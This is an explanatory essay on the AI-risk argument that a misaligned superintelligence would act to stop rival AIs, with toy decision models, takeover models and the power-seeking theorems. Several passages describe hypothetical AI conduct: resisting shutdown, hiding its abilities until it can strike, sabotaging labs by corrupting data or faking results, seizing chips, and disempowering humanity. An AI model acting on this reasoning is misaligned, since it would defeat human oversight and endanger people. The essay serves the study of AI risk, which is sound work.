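# Why a misaligned superintelligence would move to prevent any rival AI from being built

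## What are a dominant AI, a misaligned goal and a rival?

In the study of AI risk, rival prevention is the idea that a very powerful AI with the wrong goals would try to stop anyone from building another AI able to oppose it. In this scenario, people can no longer switch the first AI off, outwit it or defeat it by force, but they might still be able to build a second one with different goals and enough strength to interfere with it. On this view, the dominant AI would therefore sabotage competing laboratories, take control of the chips and data centres needed for training, and perhaps disempower the humans who could start again. No AI is dominant in this sense today. The argument is a forecast about motives, and most of its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

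### Superintelligence and misalignment

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses that word for an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field of interest. The chess program Fritz plays far better than people do but is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the control of advanced AI, writes in its position statement *The Problem* (2024) that a superintelligence would surpass humans in economic, scientific and military capacities. For the question of rivals, strategy and AI research matter most. An AI that does AI research better than its makers can judge how quickly a competitor might appear and has the skills to slow one down.

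An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended, in ways that matter for humans. Its developers may have chosen a bad target, which is called a failure of outer alignment. Or they may have chosen a good target but training instilled a different one, which is a failure of inner alignment. MIRI's *The Problem* treats inner alignment as the more fundamental problem and illustrates it with human appetites. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, including a taste for sugar and fat, which led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food.

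Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a bad goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. Even a superintelligence could have the goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis is about what is logically possible, not how likely a real laboratory is to end up with an AI with such a goal, and Bostrom is explicit that it does not make any particular goal easy to install.

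In this debate, "goal" and "want" describe an AI's behaviour and don't imply that it feels anything. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish is a small example. If its opponent blocks one plan, it finds another, and nothing the opponent does will make it stop playing to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a common misconception the idea that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

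### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. In Bostrom's example, few people have an urge to file a tax return, but most file one because not filing brings trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

Some instrumental goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom's examples include survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the thesis is the most common reason for believing that a misaligned AI would disempower humanity. Whatever the AI's final goal is, it can achieve more of it once humans can't interfere.

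Bostrom does not discuss stopping rivals under its own heading, but concludes that an AI built to calculate the digits of pi would in many situations have reason "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". A footnote adds that human beings might be such threats. Bostrom also warns, in a passage that people who cite the paper tend to leave out, that if a superintelligence is unsure whether other powerful superintelligences exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". An AI worried about rivals is in roughly that position. The general thesis does not establish that an AI would suppress every possible competitor just because survival is useful to it, so that claim needs a separate argument.

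### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

A dominant AI here means one with a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes Bostrom's 2014 book, which defines this as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as decisive depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might be far from sufficient now. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since it may require safety from every existing and future attack. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can ruin its enemies without being able to govern them or stop them from firing back.

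A government or a company could just as well hold the advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how whoever gained it by developing superintelligence could use threats or war to force all other AI programs to stop. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who hopes that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". Amodei is writing about human governments, but he is already describing a leader making its lead last.

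Many people doubt that anyone will get that far ahead. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases the usual objection before disputing it. On this view, sudden leaps in technology are rare, and one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. Progress should instead resemble the Industrial Revolution, with know-how spreading by trade and theft, runners-up only slightly behind the leader, and coalitions forming against whoever is in front. If the objection is right, no AI will become dominant and the claim about rivals will never apply, since it only covers what an AI would do once it had the advantage.

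A singleton might emerge next. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton need not be a tyranny. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic. A moral code that enforces itself would too. If the code tells its followers to favour one another, and enough people follow it, joining becomes the sensible choice for everyone else, until the code in effect governs the world. A singleton can contain many people pursuing separate ends, as a liberal democracy does. It can also be a machine that people hardly notice, which guarantees their security and does little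 else. A world government with an independent space colony within reach would not count, because the colony could still challenge it.

According to Bostrom, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as a ruinous arms race that every party would like to leave but none can leave alone. That could be a great benefit, but the danger is that the whole world depends on one singleton. When a single state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. A bad singleton has no neighbours that could do this.

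A decisive strategic advantage is therefore a capability that an agent has at some moment and could lose, whereas a singleton is an order that can keep challengers from succeeding. Consolidation is the step from the first to the second, in which an agent turns a temporary lead into control that no later challenger can undo. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes the ability to prevent threats, so an AI that could not stop a competitor from overtaking it would not be a singleton, however strong it seemed at the time. The definition describes what a singleton can do but doesn't explain why an agent would become one, so it would be circular to infer from it that an AI with a lead will *want* to consolidate that lead.

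### What counts as a rival

A rival here is another AI that has different goals and is, or could become, strong enough to block the first AI's goals. The difference in goals matters most. Bostrom points out that software agents may be able to duplicate themselves and swap memories and skills, so for some purposes it makes more sense to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or personalities. Ten thousand copies of one AI, all working towards the same outcome, might then count as a single agent. The next model from the same laboratory could be a rival if training gives it different goals. An AI that did exactly what humanity hoped for would also be a rival to a misaligned AI, which would therefore have reason to prevent the system that people would most like to build.

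Rivals differ in how far along they are, and this changes what an AI could do about them:

- **An existing rival** is already running and can act for itself. It may be able to defend itself, retaliate or offer a deal, and the dominant AI's choices resemble those of one armed state facing another.
- **A rival in training** cannot yet do any of that. It depends on a laboratory's staff, chips and electricity, and if anyone protects it, its makers do.
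- **A future rival** is only a possibility. No one has started the project, but people have the knowledge and the hardware to start it, next year or in thirty years.

The categories overlap a little, since a finished model that has never left its laboratory's servers could fit either of the first two. The argument about rival prevention mainly concerns rivals in training and future rivals. *The polarity problem*, an essay on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, calls it a "natural first thought" that an AI with substantial control over the future would use that control to keep other AIs from gaining similar power. The essay then considers the case where those other systems are not yet established enough to defend themselves. Future rivals raise a harder issue because there is no second machine to attack, so preventing one means acting on people, factories and knowledge.

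### Where the idea comes from

The worry about rivals grew out of an older one about machines that protect themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. At an AI conference in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the robot would resist being unplugged because it could not win games without power. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and take resources.

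The drives in Omohundro's talk are self-improvement, rationality, preserving one's goals, self-protection and acquiring resources. They do not include suppressing rivals. Other agents appear mostly as adversaries who exploit an irrational system and so push it to become more rational. Omohundro also considers a conflict in which an AI might deter an opponent by committing itself to costly revenge, which is a strategy for living alongside a competitor. Someone could therefore accept everything in the talk and still deny that an AI would try to keep competitors from coming into existence.

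The idea of a competitor comes from Bostrom's earlier work on singletons, where he observed that an agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence, or in molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), could use it to prevent others from catching up. This observation supports his hypothesis that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thought more likely true than not. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) quotes a passage from his 2014 book in which the front-runner gets the chance to "parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects".

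Bostrom's sentence describes an opportunity for the leading *project*, which might be a company or a government with a superintelligence at its disposal. It doesn't address whether an AI would take that opportunity, but Bostrom argues separately that the things that hold back a human organisation would restrain an AI less. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* also records the reply that power could help AIs achieve their goals, but they would not necessarily want power over the whole world. Others treated the matter as close to settled. Hoffman claims in *Paths to singleton* that any established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress new creations.

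MIRI gives "competition for control" as one reason to expect a misaligned superintelligence to disempower and wipe out humanity. Humans could threaten the AI by building a second one with different goals, so they would be a threat even if no rival existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI brought its wider case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Adler explains it in a review of the book, a space agency that loses a rocket can pay for another attempt, while a failure to control superintelligence could kill every person on Earth.

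### The claim in two parts

The claim has two parts, and they can come apart:

1. A misaligned AI with a decisive strategic advantage would act to prevent rivals, both those in training and those that humans could build later.
2. Preventing them would lead it to full control, meaning a singleton with the AI at the top and no human power able to reverse the arrangement.

The first part could be true without the second. An AI might block large training runs, monitor the world's data centres and leave the rest of human affairs alone. It would partly resemble Bostrom's barely noticeable machine in the background. Whether it had "full control" would depend on whether people could still overrule it on anything that mattered.

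An AI could also end up in full control for reasons unconnected with rivals. MIRI itself lists two other routes to human extinction. The AI might take the matter and energy that people need to live, or it might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of building on it. Either would leave the AI in control, mostly for reasons other than fear of a competitor. Evidence that an AI would seize control is therefore not enough to establish the second part, which also requires that the AI do so because it wants to prevent rivals.

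## Why would a second AI be the greatest threat, and when does stopping it pay?

An AI that humans can no longer defeat has one obvious danger left, which is that they will build something else that can defeat it. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Humans alone can no longer defeat the dominant AI.
2. A second superintelligence could defeat it, or at least deprive it of much of what it wants.
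3. The second AI's goals would probably differ from the first AI's.
4. The second AI would grow stronger with time, so leaving it alone makes the problem worse.
5. Stopping a rival is cheapest before it exists, when it can't defend itself or retaliate.

If all five hold, a dominant AI that cares about the long run has reason to act early, while its rivals are still in training or only a possibility.

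MIRI argues more briefly, in a passage on "competition for control", that a superintelligence with "an easy way to eliminate all rivals" for good will probably take it. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would find many things easy, but doesn't claim in this passage that an AI would make large sacrifices or run a serious risk to be rid of competitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) briefly mentions the same motive as an example of why AIs might wipe out humanity on purpose and not just as a side effect of other projects.

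### Which premises carry the weight

The argument depends most on the second premise. Without it, humans with data centres are no more dangerous to the AI than humans without them. The case for the premise is that a second AI could have the same advantages that let the first one beat humans, such as speed, self-copying and better research.

MIRI's own numbers make this threat less obvious. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, which gives it about two hundred years of scientific progress every week. At that rate, a rival that starts one month later is more than eight hundred years behind. MIRI cautions that technology wouldn't advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. But even if the real speed-up were a hundred times smaller, the gap would be eight years of research,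 and a newcomer that far behind might be nearly as helpless as the humans who built it.

So the second premise depends on the rival catching up, and this makes the fourth premise the weakest of the five. The argument requires a new AI to gain on the leader, which is harder to believe than that it would grow stronger in absolute terms. It could gain on the leader if the leader reaches a ceiling, if copying is easier than inventing, or if the leader has reasons not to improve itself. If none of these applies, the leader's small lead might grow.

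The third premise is more secure because it holds whether or not people have learned to control AIs' goals. If they haven't, a second training run will probably produce different unintended goals. If they have, they will give the second AI goals that suit humans, which the misaligned AI does not share. The main exception would be if similar training reliably gave two models from one laboratory nearly the same goals.

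The fifth premise is true of any single project, since a half-trained model can't fight back. But early on there are many possible projects, most of which would fail without intervention. Stopping them all could take more resources than dealing with the one that succeeds. The premise is about the resources needed to stop a rival, which an AI would have to weigh against the danger.

### A simple model of the choice

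The comparison fits in one line of algebra. The model here is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

Let full success at the AI's goal be worth 1 and total failure 0. If the AI does nothing about rivals, one arises with probability r. The AI then still achieves a share k of its goal, perhaps by winning a costly fight or by dividing the world. If it tries to prevent rivals, it pays a cost c in any case, and with probability f the attempt backfires and it loses everything. The two options are worth:

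- Do nothing: (1 − r) × 1 + r × k = 1 − r(1 − k)
- Prevent rivals: (1 − f) × 1 + f × 0 − c = 1 − f − c

Prevention is the better choice when 1 − f − c is greater than 1 − r(1 − k). Subtracting 1 from both sides and changing the signs gives:

**r(1 − k) > f + c**

The left side is what the AI expects to lose to rivals, and the right side is what it expects to lose by trying to stop them.

Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of appearing (r = 0.5) and would leave the AI with 40% of its goal (k = 0.4), while prevention has a 5% chance of disaster (f = 0.05) and uses up 1% of the goal (c = 0.01). The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 from doing nothing and 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 from prevention. Doing nothing is therefore worth 0.70 and prevention is worth 0.94, so the AI should prevent the rival.

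It takes a large change in any one number to reverse this:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Prevention stops paying when it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rival (r) | 0.50 | falls below 0.10 |
| Share of the goal kept if a rival arises (k) | 0.40 | rises above 0.88 |
| Chance that prevention backfires (f) | 0.05 | rises above 0.29 |
| Cost of prevention (c) | 0.01 | rises above 0.25 |

Smaller changes can have the same effect when combined. With a 20% chance of a rival and 70% of the goal kept, the left side falls to 0.06 and the two options tie.

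For an AI with plans for the next billion years, c hardly matters. Ten years spent watching laboratories is trivial compared with what it stands to gain, so its choice depends on whether a rival or the attempt to stop one is more likely to ruin it. An AI with a short or modest project would give c more weight.

The model also assumes that prevention either works completely or ends in disaster, when in reality it might only make a rival less likely. If prevention cut the chance of a rival from 50% to 25%, the benefit would halve to 0.15, still well above 0.06.

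The least certain number is k, because it covers everything that might happen after a rival appears. The rival might destroy the first AI, ignore it or make a deal with it, and a deal that both sides could rely on would raise k. But even a peaceful rival could leave the first AI with less. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers misaligned superintelligences that live by taking what humans produce. Where several of them compete, people can move to whichever takes the least, so each has to restrain itself. This is good for humans, as Thompson says, but each AI gets less and so has a reason to want its competitors gone. Thompson argues that a patient monopolist would still leave people something, since ruined producers would have nothing to take later, but that humans do worse under it than under competing AIs.

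The model also leaves out time. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies a related choice in which the threat is that humans will switch the AI off. The AI receives a steady reward each period but faces a fixed chance of permanent shutdown while humans control it. It can instead accept a one-time loss to seize control and be safe from then on. A discount factor represents its patience. At 0.99, the AI values a reward one period away at 99% of the same reward today.

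With that discount factor and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth about 50 periods' reward, and takeover is worth 99 minus whatever reward the AI loses in taking over. Takeover is therefore the better choice unless that loss exceeds about 49 periods' reward. A rival that would end the AI's plans could be counted in the same way as a shutdown. But the motive to remove a small, continuing threat depends heavily on how much the AI cares about the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is worth about 9.2 periods' reward and takeover at most 9.0, so the AI should leave humans in charge even if it would lose nothing by taking over.

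Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so that model has no equivalent of f, but one is easy to add. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one has no other downside, the patient AI should try whenever the chance of failure is below about 49%. A threat of only 1% per period is therefore enough to justify a gamble that would be reckless by human standards.

### Why acting early can be riskier than waiting

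In Saklakov's model, an AI that is ever going to seize control should do it at once, because delay only adds to the risk of shutdown. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the attempt can't fail. An AI that might fail but is getting stronger every month may do better to wait.

An AI can satisfy the inequality and still have good reason to wait. If we keep the earlier numbers but prevention would backfire with probability 0.25 today and only 0.05 in a year, acting today still narrowly satisfies the inequality, at 0.30 against 0.26, and is worth 0.74. If there is a 10% chance that a rival arrives during the year, waiting and then acting is worth 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.94, or about 0.89. Waiting remains better until the chance of a rival arriving that year reaches about 37%.

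Early action is also dangerous for the AI because people would notice it. An AI caught sabotaging a laboratory would reveal its hostility and some of its abilities while humans may still be able to switch it off. MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to hide its abilities and make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. If that is right, we could infer very little about what the AI will do later from a long period without interference in rival projects.

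However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a security dilemma in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down first. Each side may then have an incentive to strike early, even though both would prefer to cooperate. Saklakov similarly finds that peace is unstable if the AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover and both sides know it, because the humans will try to shut it down if it doesn't move first. For an AI in that position, doing nothing is worth much less than 0.70, so an attempt with poor odds can be the better choice.

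*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also gives reasons to doubt that even a powerful state could stop a rival's AI programme. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. An AI not much stronger than a state would face similar problems, so its f would be high. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage has a low f almost by definition, since no one could punish it for trying, but it also has the least need to hurry.

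### Outgrowing the rival instead

A leader confident of staying ahead could let rivals appear and make sure they never matter. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this strategy for countries. It is openly speculative, and it sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

When economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. Forethought argues that advanced AI could make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, because output can buy more AI labour, which produces more output. In a simple version, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches size Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t) at time t, where a is a constant, so the larger economy grows faster and its relative lead widens. If the leader starts twice as large as the follower, it will be six times as large by the time the leader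 has grown fivefold.

Trade complicates this because everyone else can pool their economies, so the leader, or its trading bloc, must start with more than half of world output. The more serious obstacle is that followers can copy the leader's technology by taking products apart, hiring people who know how they work or stealing the designs, all of which is quicker than inventing it. Forethought tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

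That effort might be easier for an AI than for a government. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that once AIs do all the sensitive research, no human employees are left to bribe or to leak secrets. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

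Forethought also estimates that a single company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, such as machinery, would have to double that capital every month for nine months to overtake the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. Forethought considers this unlikely but possible. A dominant AI that had to start from one company's assets would need the same growth.

A large enough lead can make prevention unnecessary, because outgrowing a rival raises k in the earlier model. If the leader expected to keep 95% of its goal even if a rival arose, and the chance of a rival were still 50%, leaving potential rivals alone would be worth 0.975, compared with 0.94 for prevention.

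But the lead has to protect the AI from damage as well as from competition. If attack is much easier than defence, a rival with a thousandth of the leader's resources could still do serious damage, and k would stay low however large the leader became. Outgrowing a rival may not be very peaceful either, because a leader that keeps its technology from spreading is already holding its competitors back. Forethought also describes how a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a rival that arrived later could exist but would have very few resources.

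### Would an AI fear its own successors?

An AI has to keep improving to outgrow everyone else, and its improved version might have different goals. If a more capable AI with different goals is the greatest danger to a dominant AI, the dominant AI could create that danger by improving itself.

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, makes this argument with an economic model called a jungle economy, in which the strong take what the weak have. Humans range in strength from 0 to 1. An AI that wants to make paperclips will take everything if its strength is above 1 and it always has a use for more resources. But it starts with a strength of 0, so Gans asks how it would become strong enough.

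The answer depends on two assumptions. The AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI would then stand where its human makers stood. An agent has a control problem, in Gans's definition, when it can switch on an AI that meets three conditions:

- The new AI has different interests.
- It wants more resources than the agent, and everyone no stronger than the agent, hold between them.
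- It is stronger than the agent.

An AI that specializes in gaining power would take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, when it could have had some, so it never switches the specialist on. It can still build research AIs, because they have no power to take anything. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would remain too weak to seize resources and would have to trade for them, in which case humans would be no worse off for having built it.

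Gans considers two objections. The first is that the paperclip AI might tell the specialist to gather power, hand it over and stop. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure its job was finished, and would keep going because being switched off is irreversible. The second is that a single AI might increase its own power while keeping its original goals. Gans leaves this open and accepts that if an AI can do it, the danger of a takeover returns.

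That is a big concession, because the whole result depends on it. The first assumption is also hard to believe as stated, because a specialist needs unusual skills but doesn't need a different goal from the AI that builds it. Thompson deliberately takes the harder case and assumes a superintelligence strong enough to control any AIs that work for it.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, reaches a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions. He argues that the standard reasons for humans to fear advanced AI apply equally to an AI that is considering building a better one. Copying its own goal into the new AI doesn't remove the danger if the goal refers to the AI itself. If the goal is "maximise the paperclips *I* make", each AI will want to maximise its own paperclips, and the two will compete for steel, even if they are exact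 duplicates. Salib expects such goals to be normal, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

Suppose instead that the two AIs share a single objective, so that neither can succeed unless the other does. Salib argues that they could still be rivals, because an AI often learns to want something that merely went along with reward in training. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to care about bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same objective, might discover that casting paperclips in moulds is more efficient and come to care about that. The successor is better at making paperclips, but to the first AI it is a rival that will use up the metal.

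Some upgrades look safer, such as moving to faster hardware, which requires no new training. But Salib suspects that a large change in speed alone might alter what the AI wants.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself and aligning its successors. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks this one, from easiest to hardest, is the most likely. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted in May 2024 that AI progress would level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

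So far AIs have mostly helped to build their successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in 2026, describes AI coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering, and possibly an early stage of AI improving itself. This shows that AIs can speed up the building of their successors before any AI refuses to help. It doesn't refute Salib, whose argument concerns AIs that pursue their own goals and could choose to refuse.

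Salib's argument gives an AI a reason to prevent rivals, because declining to improve itself would gain it little if human laboratories went on to build something better. It might corrupt their data, put bugs in their code, damage their hardware or produce false results to mislead researchers. Salib adds that the AI would have a motive humans don't share, since a laboratory with a better model will probably stop running the old one. He presents this sabotage as a possible benefit to humans because it might prevent them from building a superintelligence that destroys them.

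The main objection is that a capable AI might solve its own alignment problem. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that AIs working on humanity's behalf could solve alignment because they could run at great speed and in huge numbers, and would at first only have to align a system slightly more capable than themselves, which is much like the problem humans face now. A misaligned AI could use the same method to pass on its own goals. Salib replies that if alignment is easy enough for AIs to solve early, humans will probably solve it soon too. This is somewhat reassuring about AIs at roughly human level, but much less so about a superintelligence, which by definition does better research than humans. Salib accepts that superhuman AIs would probably solve alignment first.

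A dominant AI would probably come to fear its successors less but continue to fear rivals. It could ensure that its own next version shared its goals, but it would have no such control over a system that someone else was training. Being able to improve itself safely would also help it stay ahead, and with a large enough lead, it might have little need to stop others from building AI.

An AI that can't align its successors is in a worse position. It can't risk improving itself, so it can't outgrow a rival. Every laboratory that keeps working is a threat to it, so it has the strongest motive of all to stop them. But it remains only about as capable as the people it would have to stop, and they could still catch it and switch it off.

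## Would an AI with almost any goal want to prevent rivals?

Neither Omohundro's list of drives nor Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals includes stopping rivals. Anyone who thinks AIs with almost any final goal would stop rivals therefore has to derive this from the listed goals, most obviously survival, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

### From survival, goals and resources to rivals

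A second superintelligence could destroy the first, so an AI that wants to survive has some reason to prevent one from being built. Bostrom argues that an AI whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still running. An AI can have this reason to survive without valuing its own existence, and sometimes it would serve its goal better by ceasing to exist. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker one might destroy itself so that the stronger one could control the universe. Survival therefore gives an AI a reason to stop other AIs mainly when their goals differ from its own.

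A rival could also tamper with the AI's goals, for instance by hacking and retraining it. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping one's goals is in a sense more fundamental than surviving. Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that an agent can change its goal without any failure of instrumental rationality, because once the old goal is gone, the agent isn't neglecting anything it wants.

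One reply to *A Timing Problem*, on the forum LessWrong, is that people will probably build AIs that protect their own preferences, because humans are roughly like that. Such an AI ranks futures by E[Σ V_t0(s_t)], the expected sum of the values of the world's state s at every future time t, all scored by V_t0, the values the AI has now. It therefore counts a future in which it pursues something else as a loss. Even if this reply fails, the timing argument doesn't undermine most of the case for rival prevention. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to stop a rival from melting them down, whether or not rationality requires it to keep wanting paperclips tomorrow.

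A rival would also use chips, electricity and matter that the AI could use itself. If the AI always has a use for more resources, it loses whatever a rival takes. The AI might also prevent rivals without meaning to, because if it takes all the world's chips for its own projects, nobody can train another AI on them.

All of this assumes that most AIs would want these things in the first place, which two sets of theorems try to establish.

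### Taking resources from places it doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step, the AI divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the AI puts there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The AI scores the final state of each region and follows whichever plan gives the highest total score across regions.

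The AI is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score. Suppose humans live in such a region. The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a course of action in a region that gives back all the resources it needs and at some point yields extra. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually repay the energy that went into making them. They prove three results:

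1. If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the AI's best plans, then at least one best plan extracts resources from the region.
2. If the extra resources would let the AI do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts resources from the region.
3. The same is true if the AI cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

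The proofs are short, since in this model extra resources never do the AI any harm.

Their "Bit Universe" shows how this works. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Each region is a row of bits. The AI can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible outside the human region. The human region contains three 1s, and the only other region contains three 0s. If the AI leaves the humans alone, it has to burn one of the 0s to flip another, and it ends up with one 1. If it burns all three human bits, it has enough energy to flip all three 0s and ends up with three 1s.

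Caring a little about the humans wouldn't be enough to protect them. If the AI valued each 1 in the human region a quarter as much as one of its own, it would burn all three. If it valued each one three-quarters as much, it would burn one. It would be sure to leave all three alone only if it valued each one more than one of its own.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligence could take resources from both Earth and space. They are replying to people who expect it to ignore Earth because space has so much more energy. The AI would leave Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, which they find hard to believe of a planet with so much sunlight and biomass. In their model the AI also trades with humans, but only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

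The model has no second strategic agent. A region changes only in response to what the AI does there, and one region can affect another only through the AI's stock of resources. A competitor that emerged in the human region could therefore never leave it or damage anything the AI cared about elsewhere. The AI might still take the competitor's chips, but only to use them as resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their model can handle other agents only if the AI can already predict how those agents will affect the results of its actions. Their theorems support the idea that an AI might prevent rivals as a side effect of acquiring resources, but don't show whether it would do so on purpose.

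### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) asks what an AI would probably do if we knew its situation but not its goal. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states and gets a reward in each. The chance of reaching any next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

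A very small decision tree is enough to show the main result. The AI can let people switch it off, which is permanent, or it can stay on. If it stays on, it can then settle for good into outcome A or outcome B. The AI is patient, so only the place where it ends up matters. We don't know its goal, so we give the three outcomes rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in every possible order:

| Off | A | B | Best first move |
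|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Suppose an AI can either be shut down (Off) or stay on and choose between outcomes A and B. There are six ways to rank these three outcomes, and staying on is best in four of them. For every goal that favours Off, swapping the rewards of Off and A gives a goal that favours staying on. If there were a thousand outcomes besides Off, and every ranking were equally likely, Off would be best for one goal in 1,001.

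Turner and colleagues prove this much more generally. They start with any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If one set of end states contains a copy of another, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is what they mean by "most" when they write that most reward functions favour keeping options open.

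"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. An AI that is off has a power of 1/2, the average reward for that single outcome. An AI that stays on and can choose between two outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

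This holds only if the AI is patient, because an AI that cares only about its next reward has no use for later options. Turner and colleagues point out that when such an agent chooses between two rooms with random rewards, it is equally likely to enter either one, even if one leads to more places.

We can add a rival to the tree, although this goes beyond what Turner and colleagues prove. Suppose the AI can block a laboratory's training run or let it finish. If it blocks the run, it can later choose among four outcomes. If it lets the run finish, the new AI will get in its way and leave it only two. If all six outcomes are different and equally likely to be the best, blocking is right for two-thirds of possible goals. But perhaps two superintelligences could do things together that neither could do alone, and letting the run finish would lead to eight outcomes instead of two. Then blocking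 would be right for only a third. The dispute about rivals is over which tree is more realistic, and the theorem doesn't show that.

In both trees the rival is part of the environment, like the ghosts in Pac-Man, which Turner and colleagues use as an example. It affects what the AI can do, but it doesn't anticipate the AI's next move and hide, retaliate or offer a deal in response. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any others around them, but write that they "do not yet formally understand" when or why power-seeking agents would disempower others. They make other demanding assumptions too: the AI acts optimally, sees the whole state of its world and has only finitely many states to consider.

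### What the critics dispute

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and might well fail. Likewise, nearly every AI with long-term plans might be better off if no rival ever appeared, but whether it should try to stop one depends on the drawbacks and risks weighed in the previous section.

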